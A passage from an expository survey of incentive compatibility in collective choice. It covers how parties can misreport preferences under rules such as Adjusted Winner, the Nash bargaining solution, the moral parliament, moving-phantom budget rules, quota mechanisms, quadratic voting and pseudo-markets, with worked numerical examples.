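Other results concern stronger requirements than Kim's. Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl's *Efficient Compromising* (2009) considers two parties with opposite, publicly known rankings of three options. Only each party's value for the middle option is private, and the two values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose P ranks the options A, B, C and R ranks them C, B, A. A and C each give a normalized total of 1, so an efficient rule picks B whenever the two values for B add up to more than 1.

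If the rule otherwise tosses a coin between A and C, P compares B with that toss, which is worth 0.5. P should then claim that B is worth 1 if its true value is above 0.5, and 0 if it is below. The rule could let the reports change the odds of A and C, since this doesn't affect the total. But Börgers and Postl prove that no efficient rule makes both parties honest unless it gives one party all the weight.

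*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) extends this conclusion to any number of parties and options, and to preferences that may be correlated in almost any way. It considers rules that are ex ante efficient, meaning that before anyone knows their own preferences, no other rule would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's. Among these rules, only dictatorship makes honesty each party's best choice on average.

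Kikuchi and Koriyama's proof uses utilities between 0 and 1 that the rule does not normalize. A party whose best option is worth 0.6 to it and whose worst is worth 0.3 gains by reporting 1 and 0 instead. Range normalization would turn the honest report into 1 and 0 anyway, so this lie would achieve nothing. With two options, for instance, a majority vote is strategy-proof, and it is efficient when utilities are normalized. Kikuchi and Koriyama count it as inefficient because it ignores how much each party really has at stake. Their theorem is therefore strongest against groups that want to measure stakes on a common scale. Börgers and Postl's result is more relevant to groups that normalize, because it concerns lies about how much a party values the options between its best and worst.

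Neither result contradicts Kim's, because Kim aims only to beat the ranking rules and not to reach the highest possible total.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament is meant to give minorities the influence they would have under a lottery without holding one. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to a person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. In Bostrom's description, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, but the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes.

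Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the system in which votes actually set the chances "proportional chances voting". Without bargaining, it is a random dictatorship among the delegates. But if a theory has 10% of the delegates, they have a 10% chance of deciding each issue, and they can trade that chance on some issues for support on the ones they care about most. If the delegates knew that the largest bloc always wins, a majority would have no reason to bargain for those votes.

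In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% confidence in a view that recommends pork pie because she would enjoy it most. The rest of her confidence is divided among three views that forbid it, two of which, with 50% between them, allow linguine with clams. Delegates who believe in proportional chances would see a 40% risk of pork pie. Its opponents would offer a lot to remove that risk, and its supporters, who have little at stake, would accept a modest concession on another issue, so Kira would order linguine. If the delegates knew the real rule, those representing the two views that allow linguine could win without offering anything.

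The trick achieves less when there is only one decision. A commenter in the *Polymath* discussion imagines one theory that considers A vastly worse than B and a slightly more probable theory that considers A barely better. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so A wins. Another commenter suggests that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions will arise.

Kira can give her delegates a false belief because she invented them. They can't hide their preferences from her, and Bostrom stipulates that they don't blackmail one another. Real parties respond to the rule they actually face. Suppose P has 55% of the votes and favours A, while Q has 45% and favours B. If both vote for their favourites, A wins every time, and Q will soon notice that B never wins despite its supposed 45% chance. P then has no reason to offer Q anything for its votes, and the parliament becomes an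 ordinary majority vote.

Real parties could actually hold the lottery. Voting for one's favourite would then be safe if nobody bargained, but in bargaining P could still pretend to care deeply about an issue to get more in exchange for its votes. Hylland's theorem applies to the bargaining and the voting together. If the whole procedure respects unanimity and sometimes reaches compromises that a random dictatorship would not, some party can sometimes gain by misrepresenting what it wants. Parties that face many decisions together have more ways to limit this, however.

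## Dividing goods without payments

Hylland's theorem covers groups that choose one plan for everybody, where a party may have almost any preferences over the plans. Keeping parties honest is easier when a group divides goods into separate portions and each party cares only about its own. P then has no preference about how Q and R split the rest, so the rule has to work for a smaller range of preferences. Unanimity also stops being a constraint if every party wants as much as it can get of every good, because each party's favourite division then gives it everything, and no two parties share a favourite.

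If every good is split equally, no party can gain by exaggerating, because the rule ignores the reports. Parties can often do better by trading from equal shares at a price that the group sets before anyone reports. Suppose P and Q divide two goods, X and Y. P values X at 70 and Y at 30, Q values each at 50, and half of a good is worth half as much as the whole. Equal shares are worth 50 to each party. Suppose the price is 1.5 units of Y for one unit of X. P values X more than twice as highly as Y, so it offers its half of Y for a third of X. Q values the goods equally, so it accepts. Each party's share is then worth about 58 to it.

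P can't improve the price by lying. A false report could only block a trade that P wants or commit P to one it doesn't. Intensity still matters, since P would have refused the trade if it valued X at 55 and Y at 45. The rule's weakness is that the price can't adjust to the reports. At a price of 3, the two would not have traded, and both would have stayed at 50.

All this assumes that each party cares only about its own portion. But heirs may care who gets the piano, and a value system that opposes some use of land will oppose it on Q's land as much as on its own. Such parties have preferences over the whole division, so the general problem applies again.

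### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner, a two-party procedure that sets the terms of exchange from the parties' own reports. Each party spreads 100 points over the goods, which is unit-sum normalization. Each good first goes to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands over goods, or part of one, until both have the same number of points, starting with the good that has the smallest ratio of its own points to the other party's.

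If P and Q are honest, P first gets X, for 70 points, and Q gets Y, for 50. P then has to give up some of X. If it keeps a fraction f, the totals are equal when

70f = 50 + 50(1 − f)

This makes f five sixths, and each party gets about 58 points. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that gives the parties equal points, splits at most one good and leaves no way to help one party without hurting the other. Adjusted Winner is an equalizing rule in which the default is that each party gets nothing.

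These guarantees apply to the points the parties declare. If Q is honest, P's result depends on its own declaration as follows:

| P declares for X, Y | Share of X that P keeps | True value to P | True value to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 | 71% | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| 70, 30 (honest) | 83% | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| 60, 40 | 91% | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| 51, 49 | 99% | 69.3 | 50.5 |

P gains by understating how much it prefers X and loses by exaggerating it. P wins X in the first step with any claim above 50. After that, a lower claim makes P seem less well served, so P has to give up less. Understating leaves Q worse off but raises the total true value from 116.7 to 119.8, because nearly all of X stays with P, which values it more.

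P needs to know Q's report to do this safely. If Q had put 52 points on X, P's claim of 51 would have left it with Y and 3% of X, worth 32 to P instead of the 57 it would have received by reporting honestly. An honest party always gets at least half of its total value.

*Some Results on Adjusted Winner* (Samer, Pacuit and Parikh, 2005) discusses an example from Brams and Taylor in which Ann and Bob divide a Matisse and a Picasso. Ann values the Matisse at 75 points and the Picasso at 25, and Bob values them at 25 and 75. If both report honestly, each gets the painting they prefer, worth 75 points to them. If Ann knows Bob's points and declares 26 and 74 instead, she gets the Matisse and a third of the Picasso, worth 83 points to her. If both misreport in this way without expecting the other to, each gets the painting they like less, worth 25 points to them. The paper concludes that honesty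 may not always be the best policy but is the only safe one.

Even when both parties know each other's values, the procedure may have no equilibrium, because a party that wins a good by a small margin can gain by making the margin even smaller. Aziz and colleagues show that an approximate equilibrium always exists, in which one party reports honestly and the other submits almost the same report. The party that copies does better. If P copies Q, P gets nearly 70 and Q about 50. If Q copies P, Q gets about 64 and P about 50. Each party wants to see the other's report before submitting its own, so a mediator should collect sealed reports from both.

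Exact equilibria exist if one party may settle ties in its own favour. In these equilibria, no other division would be better for both parties, so at least one party does as well as it would if both were honest. The other gets half of its total value, which is at least half of what it would get if both were honest. Their combined utility is therefore at least three quarters of what it would be with honest reports. The argument assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, and Aziz and colleagues leave the case of imperfect information open.

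Brams and Taylor also proposed splitting every good in proportion to the points. P would then get 58% of X and 37.5% of Y. P's best lie, claiming about 71 points for X instead of 70, gains it less than a hundredth of a point. P therefore has little reason to lie, but each party gets only 52 points and so misses about three quarters of what it could have gained over equal shares.

### Distorting utilities in the Nash solution

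Adjusted Winner compares the parties' points, so it has to put them on a common scale. The Nash bargaining solution needs no normalization. It picks the division with the largest product of the parties' gains over the default, so if P multiplies its utilities by 10, every product becomes ten times as large and the choice stays the same. For X and Y, it gives X to P and Y to Q, for a product of 70 × 50 = 3,500, compared with about 3,403 for the Adjusted Winner division.

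The shape of a reported utility function still affects the division. When P and Q divide one unit and P's share is x, with utilities of x for P and √(1 − x) for Q, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives P about 62%. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the utilities, gives P two thirds. If Q claims that its utility is also proportional to its share, each gets half under either rule.

Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this kind of lie in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, and Kıbrıs (2002) gives the result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. If parties may declare any concave utility function, including a straight line, each does best by declaring the least concave one, whatever the other party does. With a single good this function is a straight line, so both parties declare it and split the good equally, whatever their true utilities are.

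With several goods, parties can also misstate how much they value one good relative to another. If Q knows that P will be honest, it can declare 69 for X and 31 for Y instead of its true values of 50 and 50. The Nash solution then gives Q all of Y and 28% of X, worth about 64 to Q instead of the 50 it would get by being honest. No single report is best against every report the other party might make.

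Even so, some equilibria have good outcomes, as some do under relative utilitarianism. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) had already proved a similar result for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The result covers every division that could arise if both parties had equal budgets and used their true utilities to choose what to buy, at prices that balanced supply and demand, with neither asking for more of a good than exists. Each of these divisions is also an equilibrium outcome when the parties can lie about their utilities.

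In the example, one such division arises when X and Y have the same price, so P buys X and Q buys Y. Reports of 50 for each good from both parties support this outcome. Each rule guarantees a party at least half of its declared total, so if Q reports 50 for each good, P can get at most the equivalent of one whole good, and the best such portion for P is X. Q faces the same limit but values every such portion at 50. Since the reports are identical, a tie-break decides who gets which good. Although P has lied, the outcome is the one the Nash solution would have chosen if both parties had been honest.

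This depends on the parties reaching the right equilibrium. Kıbrıs shows that if two parties divide private goods and their equilibrium reports are linear, the result must be this kind of market outcome. For a public good, which everyone uses together, he needs an extra assumption about preferences. He gives an example without that assumption in which an equilibrium leaves possible gains unused. The bargaining rule in the example is artificial, but the contrast between private and public goods is another sign that separate portions are easier to handle than shared plans.

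### Fallbacks that nobody can check

The Nash solution measures each party's gain over its fallback, which is what it would have if talks failed, so a party can also misreport its fallback. Suppose P and Q are dividing one unit of a good, each values its share in proportion to its size, and neither has any fallback. Each gets half. If P falsely claims a fallback worth 0.4 and Q believes it, P gets 0.7.

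van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, ask whether a rule can respond to such claims at all. Their example is a dollar that has to go undivided to one of two players, who get 25 cents each if they fail to agree. A player who dislikes risk has a better fallback, since a sure 25 cents is worth more to that player relative to a chance of the dollar. If everyone knew the players' attitudes to risk, the standard solutions would therefore give the more cautious player a better chance of winning.

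When these attitudes are private, the advantage disappears. Suppose both players are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement. If a rule never wastes the dollar, neither player is left with the fallback, so a cautious player and a bold one both want the highest chance of winning. Both would make any claim that raised that chance. Van Damme and Lang conclude that a symmetric rule of this kind must toss a fair coin whatever the players say.

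Van Damme and Lang proved that the rule does no better when the fallbacks are correlated, so that a good fallback for one player is evidence of a bad one for the other, if one player's gain is always the other's loss at a fixed rate and every combination of fallbacks is possible. They had expected the correlation to help. When the rate varies, the result still holds if the fallbacks are independent or one player has at most two possible fallbacks.

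A group that wants to take fallbacks into account must therefore be able to observe them, or accept that talks will sometimes fail. Failure can discourage parties from exaggerating their fallbacks, because it hurts a party with a poor fallback more than one with a good fallback. But once talks have failed, both parties know of an agreement that would be better for both.

### Paying with part of a portion

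Deliberate waste can also make the Nash division truthful. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, take goods away from each party according to how much its presence costs the others. For parties with equal weight, their partial allocation mechanism works as follows:

1. Compute the Nash division from everyone's reports.
2. For each party, compute the Nash division that the others would get without it.
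3. Let the party keep only a fraction of its portion from step 1. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in step 1 divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

In the example, step 1 gives X to P and Y to Q. Without P, Q would have both goods, worth 100 instead of 50, so P keeps half of X. Without Q, P would have 100 instead of 70, so Q keeps 70% of Y. Each ends up with a value of 35.

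To see why honesty is the best strategy, write P's final utility as

(P's utility × product of the others' utilities) / (product of the others' utilities without P)

P can't affect the denominator. If P is honest, the Nash solution maximizes the numerator, so no lie can make it larger. For example, when Q lies as before by declaring 69 and 31, it still gets a Nash portion worth 64 to it, but P's utility drops to 51. Q therefore keeps only 51% of the portion, which is worth 32 instead of 35.

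The formula resembles a well-known auction scheme in which each bidder pays for the loss it causes the others. Cole and colleagues show that the two match if one takes logarithms of the utilities. Under the formula, the parties forgo goods instead of paying money, and nobody receives those goods.

The cost is highest when parties want the same things. Two identical parties would each have half under the Nash solution, keep half of that and end up with a quarter. The other half of the resource goes to waste. For n parties with equal weight, each is sure to keep at least a fraction ((n − 1)/n)<sup>n−1</sup> of its Nash value:

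| Number of parties | Guaranteed fraction of Nash value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 10 | 39% |
| Very many | 37% (1/e) |

If every party wants a different good, the mechanism withholds nothing.

For two parties, the mechanism looks worse on these figures than splitting every good equally. An equal split also guarantees each party half of its Nash value, because a party's Nash share can't be worth more to it than all the goods together, and it wastes nothing. P and Q would get 50 each instead of 35. The mechanism is much better for larger groups with different tastes. If each of ten parties wants a different good, an equal split gives everyone a tenth of what they want, while the mechanism gives everyone all of it.

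Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee n parties more than a fraction (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash values. This limit is three quarters for two parties and approaches one half as the number of parties grows. Suppose each of two parties has a favourite good, worth 1 to it and almost nothing to the other. Both also value a large set of minor goods, worth 1 in total to each party. The Nash solution gives each party its favourite and half of the minor goods, for a value of 1.5.

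If one party pretends to like all the goods equally, the Nash solution gives it its own favourite and all the minor goods, a bundle truly worth 2 to it. A rule that guarantees a fraction r of Nash value must therefore give the pretender about 2r, so it must give each party at least that much when both are honest. But two honest parties can't both get more than 1.5, so r can't exceed three quarters.

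A truthful rule can guarantee each party more when many parties compete for each good. Cole and colleagues had in mind the Czech privatization of the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. In their second mechanism, each party has one unit of play money. Prices start at 1, and those of overdemanded goods rise until every party can spend its whole unit on a single good that offers it the best value. No party can gain by misreporting its preferences. If every good would cost at least ten units in the market version of the Nash division, each party gets at least 10/11 of its Nash value. The loss is small because a party with many competitors gives up little by receiving only one kind of good.

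Other results concern the total of unit-sum utilities. Cole and colleagues report that, for two parties, combining a version of partial allocation with a dictatorial rule guarantees two thirds of the best total. Dictatorial rules alone guarantee at most half. If the numbers of parties and goods can both grow without limit, no truthful rule guarantees any fixed fraction.

### Whether parties would honour planned waste

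After partial allocation, P and Q can see that half of X and 30% of Y are unused. Suppose they expect to share these leftovers equally. If both report honestly, P gets 57 in total and Q gets 55. If Q declares 69 and 31 instead, Q gets 57 and P gets 50. Q gains by lying because the mechanism withholds goods as a penalty, and sharing the leftovers gives part of them back. Honesty is best only if everyone believes that the leftovers will stay unused.

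Two identical parties would have even more reason to reopen the division, since each could move from a quarter to a half. Van Damme and Lang make a similar objection to wasteful bargaining rules. Parties that can't commit themselves will renegotiate once they see the waste, and if they foresee this, they may reject the rule at the outset.

Other mechanisms can also involve waste. *Who Cares More?*, a working paper on allocating services such as public housing and medical appointments, finds that when only people themselves know how strong their preferences are, the best feasible rule may involve disposing of some services. A housing authority can keep a flat empty even if the people on its waiting list object, but heirs who jointly own an estate would probably not leave half of it unused to follow a rule they had adopted themselves.

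It helps if the withheld goods go to somebody else. Cole and colleagues suggest the example of teams inside an internet company that compete for computing resources, and the company could use the withheld capacity for other work. The parties must not care about the recipient's gain. If P cares about the charity that receives the withheld goods, P no longer cares only about its own portion, and the proof of truthfulness doesn't cover it.

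### How much a lie can gain

A group may prefer to tolerate some lying if the gains from it are small. Economists measure these gains with the incentive ratio, the most that lying can multiply a party's utility, whatever the others' preferences are. For Adjusted Winner the ratio can't exceed 2, since an honest party gets at least half of its total value. P's lie multiplied P's utility by 1.19.

*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) gives bounds for Fisher markets, in which parties spend fixed budgets of play money at prices that balance supply and demand. With equal budgets and additive values, this reproduces the Nash division. The bounds depend on the parties' preferences:

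- If values add up across goods, as in the example, the ratio is at most 2.
- If a party needs goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe, it is also at most 2.
- If a party always spends the same percentage of its budget on each good (Cobb–Douglas preferences), it is at most about 1.44.

For two equal parties, the first bound is obvious because an honest party again gets at least half of its total value. The bound is more informative for a large group. Among a thousand parties, an honest one may get little more than a thousandth of its total value, and lying could still at most double that.

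The bounds fail when parties bring their own goods to the market instead of receiving budgets. A party can then influence the price of what it sells as well as what it buys, and its gain from lying can be unlimited. Under Cobb–Douglas preferences, if everyone owns at least a little of every good and the market is strongly competitive, lying can multiply a party's utility by at most the number of goods. Sharing a resource with equal budgets is therefore safer in this respect than trading private property. Still, doubling one's utility is a strong temptation, and the ratio doesn't measure the harm the lie does to everyone else.

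### How much a liar must know

Another way to measure manipulability is by how much information a cautious party would need before lying. *It's Not All Black and White* calls a lie safe if it can never leave the liar worse off than honesty. A rule's RAT-degree (for "risk-avoiding truthful") is the smallest number of other parties' reports that can be enough to give someone a safe lie that might also leave them better off. By convention, a truthful rule for n parties has degree n.

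Giving each good to whoever reports the highest value has degree 0, because reporting the maximum allowed value for every good is always safe. With at least three goods, unit-sum normalization raises the degree to 1. Every lie is then risky for an agent who knows nothing about the other reports, because everyone else might report 0 for a good the agent overstated and narrowly outbid the agent on a good it understated. Knowing one other agent's report can remove this risk, as when P learned that R had no interest in the first good.

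For two parties, degree 1 is the best a manipulable rule can do, since there is only one other report to know. In a group of a hundred, it means that learning one other party's report may be enough to manipulate the rule safely. Taking turns to pick goods does no better if there are more goods than parties. Suppose P likes X and Y equally, and knows that Q will pick Y if it is available and doesn't want X. P can safely take Y first and hope that X is still there on its next turn.

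The same paper constructs a rule of degree n − 1, under which a safe lie requires knowing every other report. The rule uses the binary digits of the reported values to choose one party to favour and one to disfavour. Any change in P's report could turn P from the favoured party into the disfavoured one, depending on what a single other party reports. The allocation is still fair in the sense that no party would envy another's bundle if one particular good were removed from it.

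The rule that gives this protection is computationally hard to carry out, and it fails if reports are normalized or capped, because a party might then secure the favoured position by reporting the cap. The rule deters lies by making their effects hard to predict, which works only on parties that refuse to take any risk. RAT-degree doesn't measure how likely a lie is to backfire, so a party that accepts a 1% risk may find profitable lies under a rule with a high RAT-degree.

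### Budgets set by medians

Every party cares how the group spends all of a shared budget, so no portion of it is private. Truthful rules still exist if the parties' preferences are simple enough. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each party has an ideal split and judges any other split by adding up its differences from the ideal across all the projects. If P's ideal is 70%, 30% and 0%, a split of 60%, 30% and 10% is 20 points away.

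Averaging the parties' ideals encourages exaggeration even under this assumption. Suppose P wants 70, 30 and 0, and Q wants 20, 30 and 50. The average is 45, 30 and 25, which is 50 points from Q's ideal. If Q claims to want 0, 30 and 70, the average becomes 35, 30 and 35, which is 30 points from Q's ideal.

With two projects, a group can prevent this by taking the median of the parties' reports and some fixed extra votes, as in the median formula for averaging equilibria. With three or more projects, the medians may not add up to 100%. Moving-phantom rules solve this by raising the extra votes, called phantoms, from 0 until the shares add up to 100%. For n parties, each project gets the same n + 1 phantoms, and its share is the median of these and the n reports for that project.

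In a version called independent markets, the phantoms for two parties are at 0, t and 2t. When t reaches 35%, the votes on each project are:

| Project | Reports of P and Q | Phantoms | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70, 20 | 0, 35, 70 | 35 |
| Second | 30, 30 | 0, 35, 70 | 30 |
| Third | 0, 50 | 0, 35, 70 | 35 |

By being honest, Q gets the same split here that it could get under averaging by exaggerating. Claiming 0, 30 and 70 would not change the split.

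Moving-phantom rules are truthful because of how a false report changes the medians. If the phantoms stayed in place, a false report could only push a project's median away from the liar's ideal. Suppose a lie pushes the medians a total of 10 points away. Their sum is then off by at most 10 points, so when the phantoms move to correct the sum, they bring the shares at most 10 points closer to the liar's ideal. The shares therefore end up no closer to that ideal than if the liar had reported truthfully.

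The argument works only if a point on one project matters as much as a point on another. Suppose each point spent on the third project bothers P more than three times as much as a point of deviation on either of the other two. P can then gain by declaring 40, 60 and 0, which changes the result to an equal split and lowers the third project's share by almost 2 points. Truthfulness under these rules therefore depends on the assumption that no party has more at stake in one project than in another, and the rules give a party no way to report such a difference.

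Moving-phantom rules also differ in how they treat majorities. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) notes that one such rule, independent markets, is proportional when each party wants the whole budget spent on a single project. If 99 parties want the first project and one wants the second, the split is 99 to 1. Under GreedyMax, another moving-phantom rule, only the highest report for each project matters, so the split would be 50 to 50.

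GreedyMax nevertheless helps answer whether moving phantoms are the only truthful rules that treat all parties alike and all projects alike, and whose outcomes never jump when a report changes slightly. De Berg and colleagues use it to show that other such rules exist. Their rules apply GreedyMax, cut any project's share down to a threshold, such as 50%, and spread the excess evenly over the other projects. These rules rely on the same assumption about preferences as before, and they can override unanimous wishes. With a 50% threshold, if everyone wants 80, 20 and 0, the group gets 50, 35 and 15.

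The new rules also can't guarantee a result closer to the average of the reports. De Berg and colleagues use this average as a benchmark for fairness because it gives each party control of an equal part of the budget. They prove that with three projects, any truthful rule with the three properties above must sometimes put one project's share at least 33 percentage points away from the average.

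## Budgets of influence over many decisions

A group that faces many decisions can take into account that some matter more to a party than others, which the median rules for budgets do not do. It can give each party a limited amount of influence to spread over the decisions, so that a party gains weight on one only by losing weight on others.

When there is only one decision, a party has nothing to give up, and the group learns little. *Dividing and Discarding* (Carrasco and Fuchs, 2008) studies two parties who must choose a point between 0 and 1, each with a private favourite that is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Under the best rule the paper finds, both parties report whether their favourite lies left or right of the midpoint. If they agree, the group discards the other half and repeats the process on the half that remains. If they disagree, it adopts the current midpoint.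 Favourites of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to 0.75, but favourites of 0.4 and 0.9 lead to 0.5, as do 0.1 and 0.6.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proves that the welfare lost by keeping parties honest becomes negligible when a group links a decision to many independent copies of itself.

### Calling one decision important

Suppose P and Q disagree about two yes-or-no decisions. Winning the first is worth 2 to P, winning the second is worth 1, and losing either is worth 0. If the group takes the decisions separately and asks how much each one matters, both parties will say 2 every time. The group then settles both by coin toss, and P expects 1.5 in total.

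Now suppose that each party may call only one of the two decisions important. A party wins a decision that it alone calls important, and a coin settles the rest. P's expected utility is then:

| | Q calls the first important | Q calls the second important |
|---|---|---|
| P calls the first important (honest) | 1.5 | 2 |
| P calls the second important | 1 | 1.5 |

P gains 0.5 by being honest, whatever Q does. If each stake is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the two parties together expect 3 from separate coin tosses and 3.25 from the linked rule. The most they could expect is 3.5, so linking just two decisions achieves half the possible improvement.

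This depends on P knowing that the parties disagree about both decisions, or having no idea where they disagree. If P knows that Q agrees with it about the first decision, P gains 0.5 by calling the second one important, because it will get its way on the first anyway. Jackson and Sonnenschein attach the same condition when they say that a party has no reason to swap its reports if it expects much the same from the others on each decision.

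### Quotas for reports

Their general method works for any number of decisions:

1. The group picks a target rule, which it would like to apply if everyone were honest. The target must be ex ante efficient.
2. The group works out how often each party should have each kind of preference. If a party's gain from a "yes" is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, each value should come up about 25 times in 100 decisions.
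3. Each party reports a preference for every decision, and must use each value exactly as often as expected.
4. The group applies the target rule to the reports, one decision at a time.

A party can't claim a gain of 2 more than 25 times, so it can only choose where to claim it. If it swaps its reports for a true 2 and a true 1, it improves its chances on the decision it cares about less but risks losing the one it cares about more. More generally, no such swap can help if the target is efficient. Swapping reports between decisions doesn't change how often the other parties face each report, so they do as well as before. If the swap helped the party, the group could have included it in the target and made that party better off without hurting anyone else, so the target would not have been efficient.

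According to the theorem, as the number of decisions grows, there are equilibria in which the fraction of lies shrinks to zero and the outcome of each decision almost always matches the target. A party that reports as honestly as the quota allows can also get close to its target utility whatever the others do, so every equilibrium gives every party close to that utility. Coalitions also gain almost nothing, but with three or more parties this requires an extra check, in which the group tests whether some parties' reports correlate with another's more than chance would explain and replaces suspicious reports with random ones.

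The proof assumes that preferences are independent across parties and decisions, that they come from a known distribution with finitely many types, and that a party's total utility is the sum of its utilities from the separate decisions.

Even an honest party has to lie when its true preferences don't fit the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of forced lies on the order of 1/√K for K decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions cut it to about a tenth. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected one detail of the theorem. A party can tell more lies than the quota forces it to, but the share of lies still vanishes as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a party's preferences over three decisions are of types A, A and B, but the quota demands one each of A, B and C. It could report A, C and B, with one lie. But if the outcome for type C would be terrible for it in the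 second decision, it will report A, B and C instead, with two lies.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how much such chains of lies matter when the number of decisions is limited or the quota is slightly wrong. In their example, a doctor must prescribe one of three medications to each of 200 patients, under a quota for each medication. On average, at most 10% of the patients get the wrong medication. If there are many patients but the quota underestimates the need for one medication by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong one. They also prove that no other mechanism without payments can improve on their general guarantee.

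The gains can disappear if the group knows nothing about the distribution. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent with different aims, and who wants the best guarantee against every possible joint distribution of circumstances. If the agent's bias is similar in each decision, linking the decisions doesn't improve that guarantee, because in the worst case the same circumstances arise in every decision and the agent has nothing to trade off.

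### Votes that a party can concentrate

A group can also give every party the same budget of votes without knowing how often each preference arises. Under storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed, parties decide how many of their votes to cast on each decision. Quadratic voting also penalizes concentrating votes on one decision, because casting v votes on a decision uses v² tokens.

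To see what the penalty does, suppose a party's stakes in the decisions are s₁, s₂ and so on, and it casts v₁, v₂ and so on. If the party is small and every decision is equally likely to be close, its chance of changing a decision is proportional to its votes there. Its expected gain is then proportional to

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

With a fixed number of votes, the party does best to put all of them on the decision with the highest stake. With a fixed budget for v₁² + v₂² + …, a small increase in the vote on decision k uses 2v<sub>k</sub> tokens and adds s<sub>k</sub> to the party's gain per unit of vote. The party should move tokens between decisions until the gain per token, s<sub>k</sub>/(2v<sub>k</sub>), is the same for all of them, which makes its votes proportional to its stakes. The same mathematics makes honesty best under a limit on variance.

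With stakes of 3 and 4 and a budget of 25 tokens, the options compare as follows:

| Votes on the two decisions | Expected gain (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 25 |
| 3.54 and 3.54 | 24.7 |
| 0 and 5 | 20 |

When some decisions are more likely to be close than others, a party casts votes in proportion to the stake times the chance that a vote matters. If the first decision is twice as likely to be close as the second, the party casts about 4.2 votes on the first and 2.8 on the second, as if the first mattered one and a half times as much, when it actually matters only three quarters as much. This does limited harm if everyone shares the same beliefs about which decisions are close, since both sides shift votes to the close decision. It does more harm if one side is better informed.

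The online forum LessWrong ran into a different distortion when its users ranked the best posts of a past year by quadratic voting. A ranking depends only on the differences between the posts' scores, so a user who likes all the posts wastes tokens by giving them all positive votes. Votes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 use 30 tokens. Subtracting their average gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which produce the same ranking but use only 5 tokens. The user can then multiply these votes by 2.4 and stay within the original 30 tokens. This gives them more influence over the ranking, but they have to vote against two posts they liked. One user suggested limiting the variance of the votes instead, and another suggested that the site subtract each voter's average automatically. Either change would remove this advantage, but some users wanted a positive vote to keep meaning that the voter liked the post.

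Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both voting systems on four propositions prepared for California's 2016 ballot. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to divide 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them. Half the participants then received one bonus vote to add to any proposition. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2 each, two with 1.5 each, or one with 2.

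In both groups, all four results were the same as under majority voting. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group's answers. A minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples with bonus votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting. On a scale where random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100%, the results were:

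| Group | Majority voting | With concentrated votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus vote | 71% | 85% |
| Quadratic voting | 94% | 98% |

These differences were not statistically significant. When the simulated voters voted as the participants had, total welfare fell in 28% of the samples that a minority won with bonus votes and in 36% of those a minority won with quadratic voting. Participants also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, while 24% should have according to theory.

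### Markets for influence

When parties compete for separate goods, a group can let a market set the price of influence. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed such a market in 1979 for assigning one good to each party. Each party gets one token and spends it on chances of receiving the goods, at prices that make supply equal demand.

Suppose three parties compete for goods X, Y and Z. P and Q value them at 1, 0.8 and 0, and R values them at 1, 0.2 and 0. A plain lottery would be worth 0.6 to P and Q and 0.4 to R. In the market, X costs 5/3 tokens, Y costs 4/3 and Z is free. R spends its whole token on a 60% chance of X and takes Z otherwise. P and Q each buy a 20% chance of X and a 50% chance of Y. P and Q still expect 0.6, while R's expected value rises from 0.4 to 0.6. R shows how little it cares for Y by giving up its chance of getting it.

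At fixed prices, no party has a reason to misreport, because an honest report gets it the best bundle it can afford. But as Braverman points out, a party in a small market can lower a good's price by pretending to want it less. Q's earlier lie about goods X and Y under the Nash solution worked this way. In the equivalent market with equal budgets, the lie cuts the price of Y from 1 token to 0.62, which leaves Q with tokens to spend on X.

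Suppose that instead of one P and one Q, there are many parties with each one's values, and the supply of goods grows in proportion. The most that a single Q can get by lying, if everyone else is honest, is then:

| Parties of each kind | Q's utility if honest | Q's utility with its best lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 64.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 50.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 50.1 |

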